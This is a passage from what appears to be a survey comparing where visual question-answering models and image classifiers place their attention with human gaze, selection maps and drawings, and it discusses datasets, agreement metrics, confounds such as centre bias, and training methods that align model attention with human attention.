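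Das and colleagues used a different correction. They dropped every human map that correlated positively with the blob and scored the models on the rest. The fixation predictor, which ignores the question, fell to −0.063, below chance, while HieCoAtt's whole-question map ranked first with 0.114. The fixation predictor's advantage over the VQA models on the full set came from the pictures in which people marked the middle. The VQA models' maps do contain a little information about where people find the answer.

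The human maps left in the reduced set lean away from the middle of the image, so any centre bias in a model map now lowers its score, and the fixation predictor was almost bound to score badly. This means that 0.114 is not 0.264 corrected for centre bias. The set is also much smaller. The standard errors grew from 0.004 to about 0.011, which suggests that only about an eighth of the data remained, if the scores varied as much as before. Without a figure for agreement between people on this set, it's hard to know whether 0.114 is low because the models did badly or because people also disagreed about these pictures.

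The researchers changed how they described the result. In June they called it "promising" that the trends among the VQA models held up on the reduced set. In the version published that November, they said the same numbers confirmed their "key finding" that the models did not attend to the same regions as people. Both descriptions fit the results, because the agreement between models and people was above chance but very low.

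### What the workers' maps record

The selection maps in VQA-HAT are only a rough substitute for gaze maps. A later eye-tracking study, *VQA-MHUG* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2021), found a correlation of 0.61 between the selection maps and gaze maps for the same questions, compared with 0.77 between the gaze maps of different people.

The workers also had a different task from the models, because they already had the answer and only had to find the part of the picture that supported it. The November paper describes this as "a verification task as opposed to actual question answering". A person who doesn't know how many players there are, for example, has to search the whole field, and a map from the chosen interface leaves out much of that search. The first interface was closer to the models' task, but its maps were less complete.

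Workers were paid per task, which encouraged them to work quickly and sharpen as little as they could. Das and colleagues welcomed this because it discouraged workers from uncovering the whole picture. But the edge of a marked region may therefore show where a worker decided to stop rather than where the useful evidence ended. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) points out the opposite error, that workers add noise when they sharpen irrelevant regions, and Sood and colleagues judged that the maps tend to overstate the relevant area.

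Small regions also cause a problem for the rank correlation, because all the places a worker never touched have the same value and therefore tie. To break the ties, the researchers added a tiny amount of random noise to the human maps and averaged the results of three runs. This puts the untouched cells in a random order that no model can predict. If a worker leaves half of the grid untouched, a model map that has no ties and ranks all the sharpened cells correctly, above all the others, has an expected score of only about 0.88. If the worker leaves 80% untouched, the expected score drops to about 0.49. The noise also lowers the agreement between people, so the ranking of the maps in the table may still hold, but the scores understate how well two maps match in the places that workers chose.

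### Necessary and sufficient regions

Das and colleagues ended their paper by pointing out that more than one region of a picture can be enough to answer a question, a problem that better data collection wouldn't solve. If the question is "What animal is present in the picture?" and a person's map covers the cat, that region is sufficient, but so is any larger region that includes the cat, up to the whole picture. A model map that covers the cat, the sofa and half the wall therefore contains everything needed to answer, even though it may correlate poorly with the person's map.

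The researchers argue that the smallest sufficient region, which would solve this by containing only what is necessary, is ill-defined if regions consist of pixels. If some of a cat's pixels are blacked out at random, people will probably still recognise the cat, so those pixels weren't necessary. The same holds for a different random selection, so many small sets of pixels would be sufficient and no particular one is *the* necessary region. The researchers leave open whether a more meaningful unit than the pixel would give the idea a clear definition.

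Questions about absence make the difficulty worse. If an image contains no dog, a worker cannot answer "Is there a dog?" by sharpening one small region, and a worker who has to sharpen as little as possible has no obvious place to stop.

Low agreement can therefore mean that a model used poor evidence, or that it used different evidence that was just as good. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, gives two examples of the second kind from Qwen2.5-VL, a modern vision-language model. When asked what type of tennis court a picture showed, the model correctly identified it as clay. The human map centred on the player, while the model map covered the orange surface and the lines. The model also correctly answered a question about which way some people were rowing. The human map followed the body of the boat, while the model map marked the oars and the splash. Agreement was negative in both cases.

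Shen also tested how useful the regions marked in the human VQA-HAT maps were to the model. One test started from a blurred picture and restored patches in the order given by a map, which roughly measures whether the highlighted regions are sufficient for the model. The other removed patches from the sharp picture in the same order, which roughly measures whether the model needs them. Over the first 30% of patches, the human maps did better on both tests than the maps from all six methods Shen tried for explaining the model's answers. On the first test, where higher is better, the human maps scored 0.50 and the best model maps 0.42. These model maps had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with the human maps.

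Scores also depend on the method used to make the model map. For the same model and human maps, Shen's six methods gave rank correlations from −0.15 to 0.25. The 2016 comparison used only attention weights, so its low scores apply to those weights and not necessarily to everything that influenced the answers.

### Are more accurate models more human-like?

HieCoAtt answered 62.1% of questions correctly and SAN answered 58.9%. HieCoAtt's whole-question map also matched human attention slightly better, so Das and colleagues suggested that agreement might rise with accuracy, and left a proper test to later work. The evidence was thin because it came from two models and a difference of 0.015 in agreement, and HieCoAtt's single-word map scored marginally below SAN's.

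Zhang and colleagues later scored three newer models on VQA-HAT. The models' accuracies come from a revised version of the VQA benchmark, so they aren't directly comparable with those from 2016.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank correlation with VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|
| MCB | 62.3% | 0.276 |
| MFB | 65.2% | 0.276 |
| MFH | 66.2% | 0.354 |

Agreement was highest for the most accurate model, but it did not rise from MCB to MFB, even though accuracy improved by three points. Zhang and colleagues also trained MCB to place its attention on image regions whose labels matched the question or answer. Its agreement rose to 0.517 while its accuracy stayed at 62.2%. When they kept this attention training at full strength throughout, agreement reached 0.580 and accuracy fell to 60.5%. So a model's attention weights can become much more human-like without its answers improving.

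Using real gaze data, Sood and colleagues found the expected trend among four models, but a fifth, the most accurate, matched human gaze least closely. Results for recent models are inconclusive. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of about −0.20 with VQA-HAT for two vision-language models. Shen attributes such low values to a mapping method that favours small, scattered regions, and got 0.25 using a different model and method. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* nevertheless presents the 2016 suggestion as established, omitting the original "slightly" and the call for further tests.

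## Eye tracking while people answer questions about images

The workers who made the VQA-HAT selection maps already knew the answers, so their maps can't show how someone searches a picture for an answer. Two later projects recorded gaze while people worked out the answers. *AiR* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the AiR-D dataset, which links gaze to the steps of reasoning and to whether the viewer answered correctly. VQA-MHUG (Sood and colleagues, 2021) includes gaze on the words of the question as well as on the image. Both projects compared people with leading VQA models from about 2017 to 2020, so the results apply to an earlier generation of models.

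### The AiR-D recordings

AiR-D takes its pictures and questions from the GQA dataset (Hudson and Manning, 2019). GQA uses photographs from Visual Genome, in which people had drawn boxes around objects and noted the objects' attributes and relations. Software turned these labels into questions, so every question comes with a list of the operations that lead to its answer.

Chen and colleagues wanted questions that make people search the picture. They kept pictures with at least 16 labelled relations, and questions whose relevant objects cover no more than 4% of the picture. One of the researchers then chose 987 pictures and 1,422 questions by hand, checking that each question had a single clear answer.

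Twenty participants wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker. They read a question for as long as they liked, looked at the picture for three seconds, then saw the question again and answered it. They were right 77.6% of the time. Everyone answered 479 questions correctly, and 934 got a mix of right and wrong answers. The researchers combined all viewers' fixations into one gaze map per question, and also made separate maps for viewers who answered correctly and those who didn't.

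The question had some effect on where people looked, but their gaze was still similar across different questions about the same picture. *Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study, compared gaze maps for such questions. Across 299 pictures, the Spearman correlation between these maps was 0.71. It was 0.68 for fixations in the first second and 0.44 for those in the third. A model map could therefore match gaze fairly well just by marking whatever draws the eye, whether or not it helps answer the question.

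### Splitting a question into steps

GQA has 127 types of operation, which Chen and colleagues grouped into eight:

- *Select* finds all objects of a category.
- *Filter* keeps those with a given attribute.
- *Relate* connects objects through a relation such as "on" or "wearing".
- *Compare* sets an attribute of several objects side by side.
- *Query* asks for the value of an attribute.
- *Verify* checks whether an object has a given attribute.
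- *And* and *or* combine earlier results.

Each operation has its own relevant regions, which the researchers took from the labelled boxes.

The AiR-E score measures how strongly a map highlights the regions that a step needs. It first rescales the map $A$ using its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then averages the rescaled values inside a labelled box $B$ of $|B|$ pixels:

$$A^*(x)=\frac{A(x)-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \text{AiR-E}(B)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}A^*(x)$$

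AiR-E is calculated much like NSS, but with labelled boxes in place of fixations, so gaze maps and model maps can be scored against the same boxes. A score of zero means that the box received no more attention than the average part of the picture. If a step has several candidate boxes, its score is the highest among them. For *relate*, *compare* and *and*, which need more than one group of objects, AiR-E averages the best box score from each group.

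Hudson and Manning break the question "What color is the apple on the white table?" into four operations. Suppose the picture also contains a brown table, and a map's rescaled values average 0.5 in the brown table's box, 1.0 in the white table's and 4.0 in the apple's. These values give the following scores.

| Step | Relevant regions | AiR-E |
|---|---|---|
| Select: table | Both tables | 1.0 (the higher of 0.5 and 1.0) |
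| Filter: white | The white table | 1.0 |
| Relate: apple on the table | The white table and the apple | 2.5 (the mean of 1.0 and 4.0) |
| Query: colour | The apple | 4.0 |

When a question asks about an object that isn't in the picture, such as a red bottle, the relevant regions are instead up to 20 objects in the picture that often appear alongside bottles in other pictures. A map is scored on its best result among these objects' boxes, so a high score means much less here than it does for the apple.

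### Attention on the relevant regions

Chen and colleagues scored people and models on all eight operations. Their main example was UpDown, a model that Anderson, He and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*. Chen and colleagues tested two forms of it. The grid-based form computes an attention weight for each cell of a regular grid, and the object-based form computes one for each box that an object detector has already drawn around a likely object. The table gives average AiR-E scores.

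| Operation | People who answered correctly | People who answered wrongly | Object-based model | Grid-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 2.95 | 1.98 | 1.59 | 0.15 |
| Filter | 2.93 | 1.76 | 1.52 | 0.25 |
| Relate | 3.58 | 2.38 | 2.24 | 0.31 |
| Compare | 2.72 | 1.86 | 1.20 | −0.11 |
| Query | 4.17 | 2.03 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| Verify | 3.58 | 2.51 | 2.09 | 0.14 |
| And | 2.26 | 1.54 | 1.33 | 0.00 |
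| Or | 2.53 | 1.36 | 1.86 | 0.41 |

The grid-based model put only slightly more attention on the relevant objects than on the rest of the picture. The coarse grid doesn't explain its low score, because a map with one bright cell over a small object would score very high. The object-based model scored much closer to people, and on *query* and *or* it scored above the people who answered wrongly. Versions with Transformer attention gave similar results, as did two other VQA models.

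People who answered correctly scored higher on every operation than people who answered wrongly. In one example, people were asked whether there was a bag to the left of the girl wearing jeans. Those who answered correctly looked at the jeans, the girl and the bag, while those who answered wrongly were drawn to an eye-catching skirt.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers built the maps. The 479 questions that everyone got right count only toward the score for correct answers, and their images were probably easier to search. Maps for wrong answers also combine gaze data from fewer viewers, so they are patchier, which increases the standard deviation and lowers AiR-E somewhat. People who answered correctly looked at much the same places as people who answered wrongly. When Chen and colleagues compared the two groups, the AUC was 0.872, against 0.895 when they compared people who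 answered correctly with one another.

### Does better attention go with better answers?

For each operation, Chen and colleagues also correlated AiR-E with performance across questions. They measured human performance as the share of people who answered correctly, and a model's performance as the score it gave to the correct answer.

| Operation | People | Object-based model | Grid-based model |
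|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Query | 0.28 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Verify | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Relate | 0.21 | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| And | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Or | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Select | 0.13 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Filter | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.08 |

The researchers concluded that performance is more consistent with attention in people than in the models, and that grid-based maps do not reflect how a model reaches its decision. The table mostly supports this, with the clear exception of *query*, where the object-based model's correlation was higher than people's and another object-based model, MFB, reached 0.37.

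Even the highest human correlation, 0.33, accounts for only about 11% of the variation between questions. It also does not show that looking at the right place produced the right answer. A small or half-hidden object is hard to find and hard to recognise, so difficult questions could lower both the gaze score and the accuracy of the answers.

Models can also answer correctly without using the relevant region by guessing from the question. Hudson and Manning found that a model without access to the picture answered 42.1% of GQA questions correctly, compared with 54.1% for strong VQA models and 89.3% for people. Results for *or* questions fit this explanation. The grid-based and object-based models both gave the correct answer an average score of 0.81, even though their AiR-E scores were 0.41 and 1.86. People answered 73% of these questions correctly.

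Chen and colleagues also give individual examples of the mismatch. One model correctly answered a question about whether a boy was wearing glasses, but its attention was on other boys, who weren't wearing any either. Another model correctly directed its attention to a policeman but failed to recognise him.

A more direct test is to change the attention weights and see how the answers change. When the researchers replaced a trained UpDown model's weights with random ones, accuracy dropped by 7.39%. When they replaced them with weights based on the labelled regions, it rose by 8.00%. The object-based weights therefore affected the answers, and better ones would have helped. However, the labelled regions also give the model information it would otherwise have to work out, because someone has already interpreted the question and found the objects.

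### The order of attention

To recover the order of people's gaze, Chen and colleagues divided the three seconds of viewing into three equal parts and calculated AiR-E for each part and each reasoning step.

In the first second, people's gaze was not very accurate for any step. It stayed near the middle of the picture, partly because the set-up placed the first fixation there. Its correlation with a central blob was 0.47, compared with 0.15 later on. In the next second, accuracy improved for all steps, especially the early ones. In the last second, people who went on to answer correctly moved their gaze to the regions for the later steps, while the gaze of people who went on to answer wrongly became less accurate. For the question about the apple, people who answered correctly would find the white table first and then settle on the apple.

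The models showed no such progression. The researchers tested several that compute multiple sets of attention weights, often called "glimpses". In the Stacked Attention Network, which the 2016 study had also tested, the first glimpse already favoured the regions for the fourth step, and later glimpses added little. The other designs consistently matched the regions for the third or fourth step best and largely missed those for the early steps.

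This difference means more for some attention designs than for others. Multi-head attention computes its glimpses in parallel, so they have no order that could follow the reasoning. Compositional attention, which Hudson and Manning developed in earlier work, runs in sequence and was meant for step-by-step reasoning, so its failure to follow the steps is more informative. But this model still receives the features of every object at once, so it can in principle combine "apple", "on" and "white table" without attending to them one after another. A person may need to find the white table before knowing which apple to look at.

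### Training a model to follow the steps

Chen and colleagues then developed AiR-M, a training method that teaches a model to go through the operations in order. At each step $t$, the model predicts the operation and computes attention weights over the object boxes. It then averages the weights from all the steps and uses the result to answer. Training minimises the sum of three kinds of error:

$$L=L_{\text{ans}}+\theta\sum_t L_{\alpha_t}+\phi\sum_t L_{r_t}$$

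Here $L_{\text{ans}}$ is the error in the answer, $L_{\alpha_t}$ is the difference between the attention weights and the labelled regions for step $t$, and $L_{r_t}$ is the error in the predicted operation. The factors $\theta$ and $\phi$ weight the last two terms, and $\theta$ shrinks to zero over training. The target regions come from GQA's labels, so AiR-M is not supervised by gaze.

On a GQA test set, AiR-M raised UpDown's accuracy from 51.3% to 53.5%. It also improved two other models, MUTAN by 1.0 percentage points and BAN by 3.2. An earlier method that trains on human-like attention maps lowered UpDown's accuracy to 50.0%.

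In the researchers' own checks, AiR-M improved UpDown's accuracy only when the training included both the regions and the operations. Training on the regions alone gave 50.3%, lower than with no extra training, and training on the operations alone gave 50.0%. This makes the AiR-M result weaker evidence that attending to the right regions improves answers. Combining the regions for all the steps into a single target map gave 52.8%, so the step-by-step order accounts for only 0.6 points of the gain.

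AiR-M also brought the model's attention closer to the labelled regions, though not for every operation. The model's AiR-E score rose from 1.38 to 2.55 on *compare*, nearly the human average of 2.67, and from 2.72 to 4.05 on *verify*, above the human score of 3.63. On *query*, it fell from 3.65 to 3.34.

### Gaze on the picture and the question

Sood and colleagues collected the VQA-MHUG dataset from 49 participants, using a tracker that recorded both eyes 2,000 times a second. Participants read a question until they understood it, then looked at the picture for as long as they needed. The dataset covers 3,990 question-picture pairs from a standard VQA benchmark, with recordings from three people for each pair. The researchers chose questions that are easy for people but hard for machines, and spread them over 12 types of reasoning, such as counting, colour and reading text.

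To check that the gaze maps covered the areas needed to answer the questions, Sood and colleagues masked 300 of the pictures to show only the areas people had looked at. Two new participants answered 62.4% of the questions correctly from the masked pictures, compared with 63.9% for people who had seen the full ones. The researchers did not report how many of these questions people could answer without seeing the picture.

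They then compared gaze with the attention weights of five models that won or came second in the annual VQA Challenge between 2017 and 2020. They trained each model 12 times from different random starting points and kept the best nine runs. MCAN appears twice, once with a grid and once with object boxes. The table shows accuracy and average Spearman correlations with gaze.

| Model | Accuracy | Correlation on the picture | Correlation on the question |
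|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid | 70.2% | 0.509 | −0.059 |
| MCAN, object boxes | 67.2% | 0.602 | −0.042 |
| Pythia | 66.0% | 0.584 | 0.251 |
| BAN | 65.9% | 0.582 | −0.132 |
| MFB | 65.1% | 0.530 | 0.225 |

For attention to the image, agreement with human gaze rose with accuracy across the four models that used object boxes, but the grid version of MCAN did not fit this pattern. All five models scored well below the human ceiling of 0.769 and not far above the 0.473 for a fixed central blob. Their lead over the blob is probably smaller than it appears, because the researchers scored the blob against individual viewers' maps but the models against the average of three viewers' maps, which is easier to match.

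Agreement between model attention and human gaze on the question text was low for every model, and close to zero for the two most accurate ones. But averages for whole models can hide a relationship within each one, so Sood and colleagues ran a regression for each model across individual questions to estimate whether it was more likely to be right when its attention was closer to human gaze, on the question text and on the picture.

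All five models were more likely to answer correctly when their attention to the words of the question agreed more closely with human gaze. The *t*-values, which compare the size of an effect with its uncertainty, ranged from 2.20 for BAN to 5.50 for MCAN with object boxes. Agreement on the picture was a strong predictor of correct answers for MCAN with a grid (8.32) and for BAN (3.62), but had almost no effect for MFB or for MCAN with object boxes. The researchers also counted the effect for Pythia as significant, although its *t*-value of 1.83 would pass the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test.

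Sood and colleagues' regression doesn't establish their conclusion that making attention to the text more human-like would improve all five models. It included only the agreement scores and their interaction, not the length or type of the question. If colour questions, for example, were easier to answer and the models' text attention was also closer to human reading on them, agreement would predict accuracy without contributing to it. A *t*-value also doesn't show how much accuracy would change. MCAN answered the most questions correctly even though its text attention bore no resemblance to human reading on average.

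MCAN's maps are also harder to interpret because MCAN is a Transformer that mixes information between words and between parts of the picture over many layers. It is unclear how the weights in those layers relate to the original input, so the researchers used only the weights from a final step that condenses everything into one vector. By then, the vector for one word may contain a good deal of information about other words, so the model may have used a word even if its weight is low.

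### What object proposals do to the comparison

In both projects, object-based models matched people better than grid-based ones, but the object-based models also relied on earlier labelling by people. The detector that Anderson and colleagues used was trained on about 98,000 Visual Genome photographs in which people had labelled 1,600 kinds of object and 400 kinds of attribute. It picks out up to 100 boxes in a picture before the model uses the question. The model then assigns attention weights only to these boxes, which contain things that people would consider worth naming.

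This matters most for AiR-D, because its questions and relevant regions also come from Visual Genome labels. An object-based map consists of boxes much like those AiR-E counts as correct. The detector had probably also trained on many of the same pictures. AiR-D comes from GQA's validation set, and Stanford University warns on its GQA page that object features trained on Visual Genome may produce "false" scores on that set because the pictures overlap. People had no such advantage, so their lead over the object-based models may be larger than the AiR-E scores suggest. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) avoided most of this overlap by training its detector only on pictures from GQA's training set.

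Object boxes also shape a map regardless of the question. They often overlap on prominent objects, where people tend to look, so a map that weighted every box equally would already be brightest there. Neither project reports how well such a map would score, so it's hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from the model's choice of boxes and how much from the detector.

The boxes themselves do little for accuracy. *In Defense of Grid Features for Visual Question Answering* (Jiang, Misra and colleagues, 2020) compared object boxes with grid features from a detector trained on Visual Genome. The grid gave 64.4% accuracy and the boxes 64.3%. A grid of the same size from a network trained on ordinary image classification gave 61.5%. The benefit therefore came mainly from the Visual Genome labels rather than from dividing the picture into objects. The grid-based model in AiR-D lacked this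 training, so its low scores can't be attributed to the grid alone.

The two versions of MCAN in VQA-MHUG offer a fairer comparison, since both used features trained on Visual Genome, although from different underlying networks. The version using object boxes agreed more closely with gaze than the grid version (0.602 against 0.509), but its accuracy was three points lower. Example maps from Jiang and colleagues suggest one reason for the closer agreement. Attention over boxes tends to cover whole objects, while attention over a grid may mark only the part of the relevant area needed to answer the question, such as a patch of a snowfield.

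## Image classifiers compared with people viewing objects and scenes

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Neither the classifier nor a person doing the same task is given a question that directs them to a particular part of the picture. Most studies comparing the two have varied the network or the method of making its attention map. Müller and colleagues kept both fixed and varied the human data, using three methods to record which parts of a picture people use, for three kinds of picture.

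### Three human maps of the same pictures

Twenty-five people sorted 60 photographs into six categories by pressing a key for each. Twenty photographs showed objects (lighthouses or windmills), where a single object determines the category. Twenty showed indoor scenes (offices or dining rooms), which all contain tables and chairs, so the category depends more on the combination of objects. The last 20 showed landscapes (deserts or wheat fields), where no single object defines the category.

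All 25 participants went through the pictures three times. The first time, they chose a category while an eye tracker recorded their spontaneous gaze. The second time, the researchers asked them to look deliberately at the areas that mattered most for their decision, a task called gaze-pointing. The third time, they pressed the key and then outlined the relevant area with the mouse, which gave a selection map. The researchers combined all participants' data into one map for each picture and task.

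The network was ResNet-152, a convolutional network trained on 365 scene categories. Grad-CAM produced its maps, which always showed the evidence for the correct category, even when the network had chosen another. The map for a misclassified picture therefore doesn't show the basis for the network's answer.

The main score, called the Dice score, reduces each map to the brightest 5% of its area and measures how far two such areas, $A$ and $B$, overlap:

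$$D(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Because the two areas are the same size, the score is the fraction of each area that overlaps the other. An area placed at random would score 0.05 on average. The table gives the mean scores.

| Maps compared | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze and Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Gaze-pointing and Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
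| Drawing and Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Spontaneous gaze and gaze-pointing | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Spontaneous gaze and drawing | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Gaze-pointing and drawing | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The effect of the human task on agreement with Grad-CAM depended on the kind of picture (p < 0.001 for the interaction). For objects, drawings agreed best, and spontaneous and deliberate gaze differed little. For indoor scenes, spontaneous gaze agreed least. For landscapes, agreement was low for every task, and the differences between tasks were not statistically significant.

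People's own maps also differed most for landscapes. One part of a desert is as good as another for recognising it, so some participants outlined all the sand and others picked a small patch. Their drawings overlapped with their spontaneous gaze by only 0.17. The two kinds of gaze map overlapped by 0.44, so people looked at much the same places both times. Random looking therefore can't explain why Grad-CAM scored only 0.13 against them. Centre bias, which the study did not correct its scores for, may explain some of that low score. In landscapes, people's gaze leaned towards the middle even when nothing informative was there, while the Grad-CAM maps showed no such tendency.

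### A second score gives a different pattern

The interaction disappeared when the maps were scored by Pearson correlation, which uses the whole map. Drawings correlated with Grad-CAM at 0.52 to 0.55 for all three kinds of picture, while maps from the two gaze tasks correlated at only 0.24 to 0.33.

The two measures differ most for drawings of landscapes, where the overlap was close to chance but the correlation was 0.55. If many participants outline most of a desert, their combined map is nearly uniform over a wide area, and small differences determine which 5% is brightest. The correlation doesn't have this problem, because it rises when both maps separate the sand from the sky. The near-chance overlap is therefore weak evidence that people and the network relied on different parts of the landscape.

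Broad maps might also correlate better with other broad maps. Grad-CAM gave at least some weight to every part of the picture, and the drawings for indoor scenes together covered 74% of it on average, compared with 19% for spontaneous gaze. Müller and colleagues rejected this explanation because drawings and gaze correlated better for indoor scenes than for objects, even though the areas they covered differed more. The object pictures also count against it, because drawings correlated much better with Grad-CAM than spontaneous gaze did (0.55 against 0.31) while covering only slightly more of the picture (14% against 11%).

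It is unclear how far these results extend to other pictures, because each kind of picture included only two categories. Of the two indoor categories, dining rooms gave results like those for objects, because both people and the network focused on the table, while offices gave results like those for landscapes. The task order was also fixed, so people had seen every picture once before gaze-pointing and twice before drawing, which may have made the two gaze maps more alike.

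### Why gaze includes wrong guesses

Once people have taken in the general layout of a scene, they use what they know about similar scenes to decide where to look. Someone who thinks a room may be an office might look at the desk for a computer, and someone who sees a coastline might look along it for a lighthouse. The gaze map includes these fixations even when the expected object isn't there.

Grad-CAM maps don't include guesses about where to look, because the network doesn't search the image. People's drawings can also leave out these guesses, because people draw after they have decided.

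Other fixations have little to do with the decision, such as those on boats in the lighthouse pictures. Müller and colleagues note that people may also have been looking around while they tried to remember which key to press. It isn't always clear which fixations are distractions, though. People always looked at anyone who appeared in an office, but they also included the person in their drawings, so they apparently thought a person helped to identify the room.

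If wrong guesses built up during viewing, the first fixation alone should agree better with the network than the full recording does. The researchers found almost no difference. Using only the first fixation changed the overlap with Grad-CAM from 0.24 to 0.26 for spontaneous gaze and from 0.26 to 0.25 for gaze-pointing, so later wrong guesses can't explain much of the disagreement in this study. They may matter more in harder tasks, since telling a desert from a dining room requires hardly any search. The analysis also left out fixations shorter than 180 milliseconds, which probably removed some brief checks.

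Some of the disagreement came from the network. In a picture of a lighthouse in a city, Grad-CAM highlighted a car, and in one of a lighthouse in the snow, it missed the lighthouse completely. Even in more typical pictures, it tended to mark the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill, while people looked at and outlined the more distinctive upper part.

### Two earlier eye-tracking comparisons

Earlier studies had used very different viewing tasks. In *Do Humans Look Where Deep Convolutional Neural Networks "Attend"?*, Ebrahimpour, Falandays and colleagues (2019) gave 15 students five seconds to name aloud as many objects as they could in each of 200 photographs. Of the model maps tested, class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, came closest to the students' gaze. The researchers measured closeness by the average difference in brightness at each pixel, but most of a gaze map is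 dark, so even a blank map can do fairly well. The task also encouraged people to look at everything, whereas a class activation map shows the evidence for one category.

van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, went to the other extreme. They showed pictures to the left or right of where 45 people were looking and analysed the first 150 milliseconds after each person's gaze reached the picture, which leaves time for about one fixation. A network called vNet agreed with this early gaze better than a standard ResNet did. In vNet, the area of the picture that each unit responds to grows from layer to layer roughly as it does in the human visual system.

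A student naming every object in a photograph and a person making one quick eye movement on the same photograph produce quite different gaze maps. Based on the findings of Müller and colleagues, the viewer's task is therefore another reason why scores from different studies aren't on the same scale.

### Agreement falls as classifiers become more accurate

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used human maps from a single source to compare 84 networks that classify pictures from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories.

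The human maps came from ClickMe, an online game in which a player marks the parts of a picture that matter most for recognising the object. The game copies those parts onto a blank canvas, and the player's partner, a neural network, tries to name the object from them as quickly as possible. Each pixel's value in the final map is the probability that players marked it. ClickMe covers 196,499 pictures, but players may have learned to mark whatever helped the network. A smaller version called Clicktionary, with 200 pictures, avoids this problem by using a human partner.

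The researchers needed one kind of map that would work for every network design, so they chose the gradient map, an attribution map that records how much the score for a category would change if each pixel changed slightly. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the gradient map and the human map, then divided it by a human ceiling of 0.66, the correlation between the average maps of two random halves of the players.

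DenseNet121 matched people best, reaching 38% of the human ceiling, a correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of pictures correctly but reached only 22% of the ceiling. BagNet33 also reached 22% but classified only 63% of pictures correctly, so low accuracy doesn't guarantee human-like maps. The pattern is an upper limit on agreement at each level of accuracy, and that limit falls among the most accurate networks.

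Some of this modest agreement may reflect centre bias. The average of all the ClickMe maps is brightest in the middle, probably because objects in ImageNet pictures tend to be centred. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched individual human maps better than this fixed average did.

Because gradient maps look grainy, Fel and colleagues checked whether the trend only reflected noisier maps from newer networks. They shrank the maps by factors of 4 and 16, which averages out fine noise, and the trend remained. They also found it with the Clicktionary maps, so the network partner in ClickMe can't be the whole cause.

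Another experiment compared people with networks without using model maps. The researchers showed 199 people greyscale pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important region visible and gave them 550 milliseconds to look and decide whether the picture contained an animal. The networks classified the same pictures, and the researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the region became visible. Here too, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to resemble people less. This result is useful support for the earlier finding because noise in the gradient maps can't affect it. However, the networks that resembled people most in this experiment weren't reliably the ones that agreed best with the Clicktionary maps (a non-significant correlation of 0.21), so the two tests partly measure different things.

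The researchers offer two explanations for the trend. Recent networks may have become better than people at this benchmark, perhaps by using useful information that people miss. Or they may gain accuracy from shortcuts, features that happen to go with the right label in ImageNet, such as a typical background. Because some ImageNet labels are wrong, it is hard to tell whether a network recognizes objects better than people do or is only better at predicting the labels. The human maps focused on parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, and included less of the surroundings than the networks' maps did. This fits the shortcut explanation, but the surroundings can also be legitimate evidence of what an object is.

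Later papers repeat the finding without testing it on newer classifiers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the trade-off for the same three sets of human data, and *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* cites the 2022 result. The second paper also provides indirect evidence from captioning models. Models that used a convolutional network to process the image matched human gaze 6 to 17 percentage points better than models that used a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches and uses attention to combine information from them. The paper's best captioning model also matched gaze about as well as two VLMs with more than a hundred times as many parameters. Neither comparison isolates the effect of classification accuracy, so it is uncertain whether the trend holds for classifiers developed after 2022.

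### Training the agreement back in

Fel and colleagues also developed a training method, the neural harmonizer, that rewards a network for producing gradient maps like the ClickMe maps. The training error is

$$L=\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert z(P_i(g))^{+}-z(P_i(h))^{+}\big\rVert_2+L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

Here $g$ is the network's gradient map, $h$ is the human map, and $P_i$ reduces a map to the $i$-th of $N$ resolutions. Matching at several resolutions matters because players' clicks are only roughly accurate. The function $z$ rescales each map to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the plus sign keeps only the above-average parts, so the networks don't have to match the human map's low values. $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error, and the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta_j$ small. The factors $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$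 set how much the first and last terms count. Training pictures without a human map contribute only to the classification error.

The method raised a vision transformer's agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling on pictures not used in training, and the model's accuracy rose by 4%. Agreement and accuracy also improved for two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. A fourth network, EfficientNetB0, gained a lot of agreement but very little accuracy. When the researchers trained VGG16 and ResNet50 with the same recipe but without the human maps, the networks only matched their published accuracy, so the maps seem to have helped those two. The researchers describe no such check for the vision transformer, so some of its gain could come from the recipe.

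The method trains models to agree with ClickMe, so higher agreement is expected. The animal experiment is better evidence because it played no part in the training. In that experiment, the harmonized vision transformer also became more like people, needing a similar amount of the important region to reach a decision.

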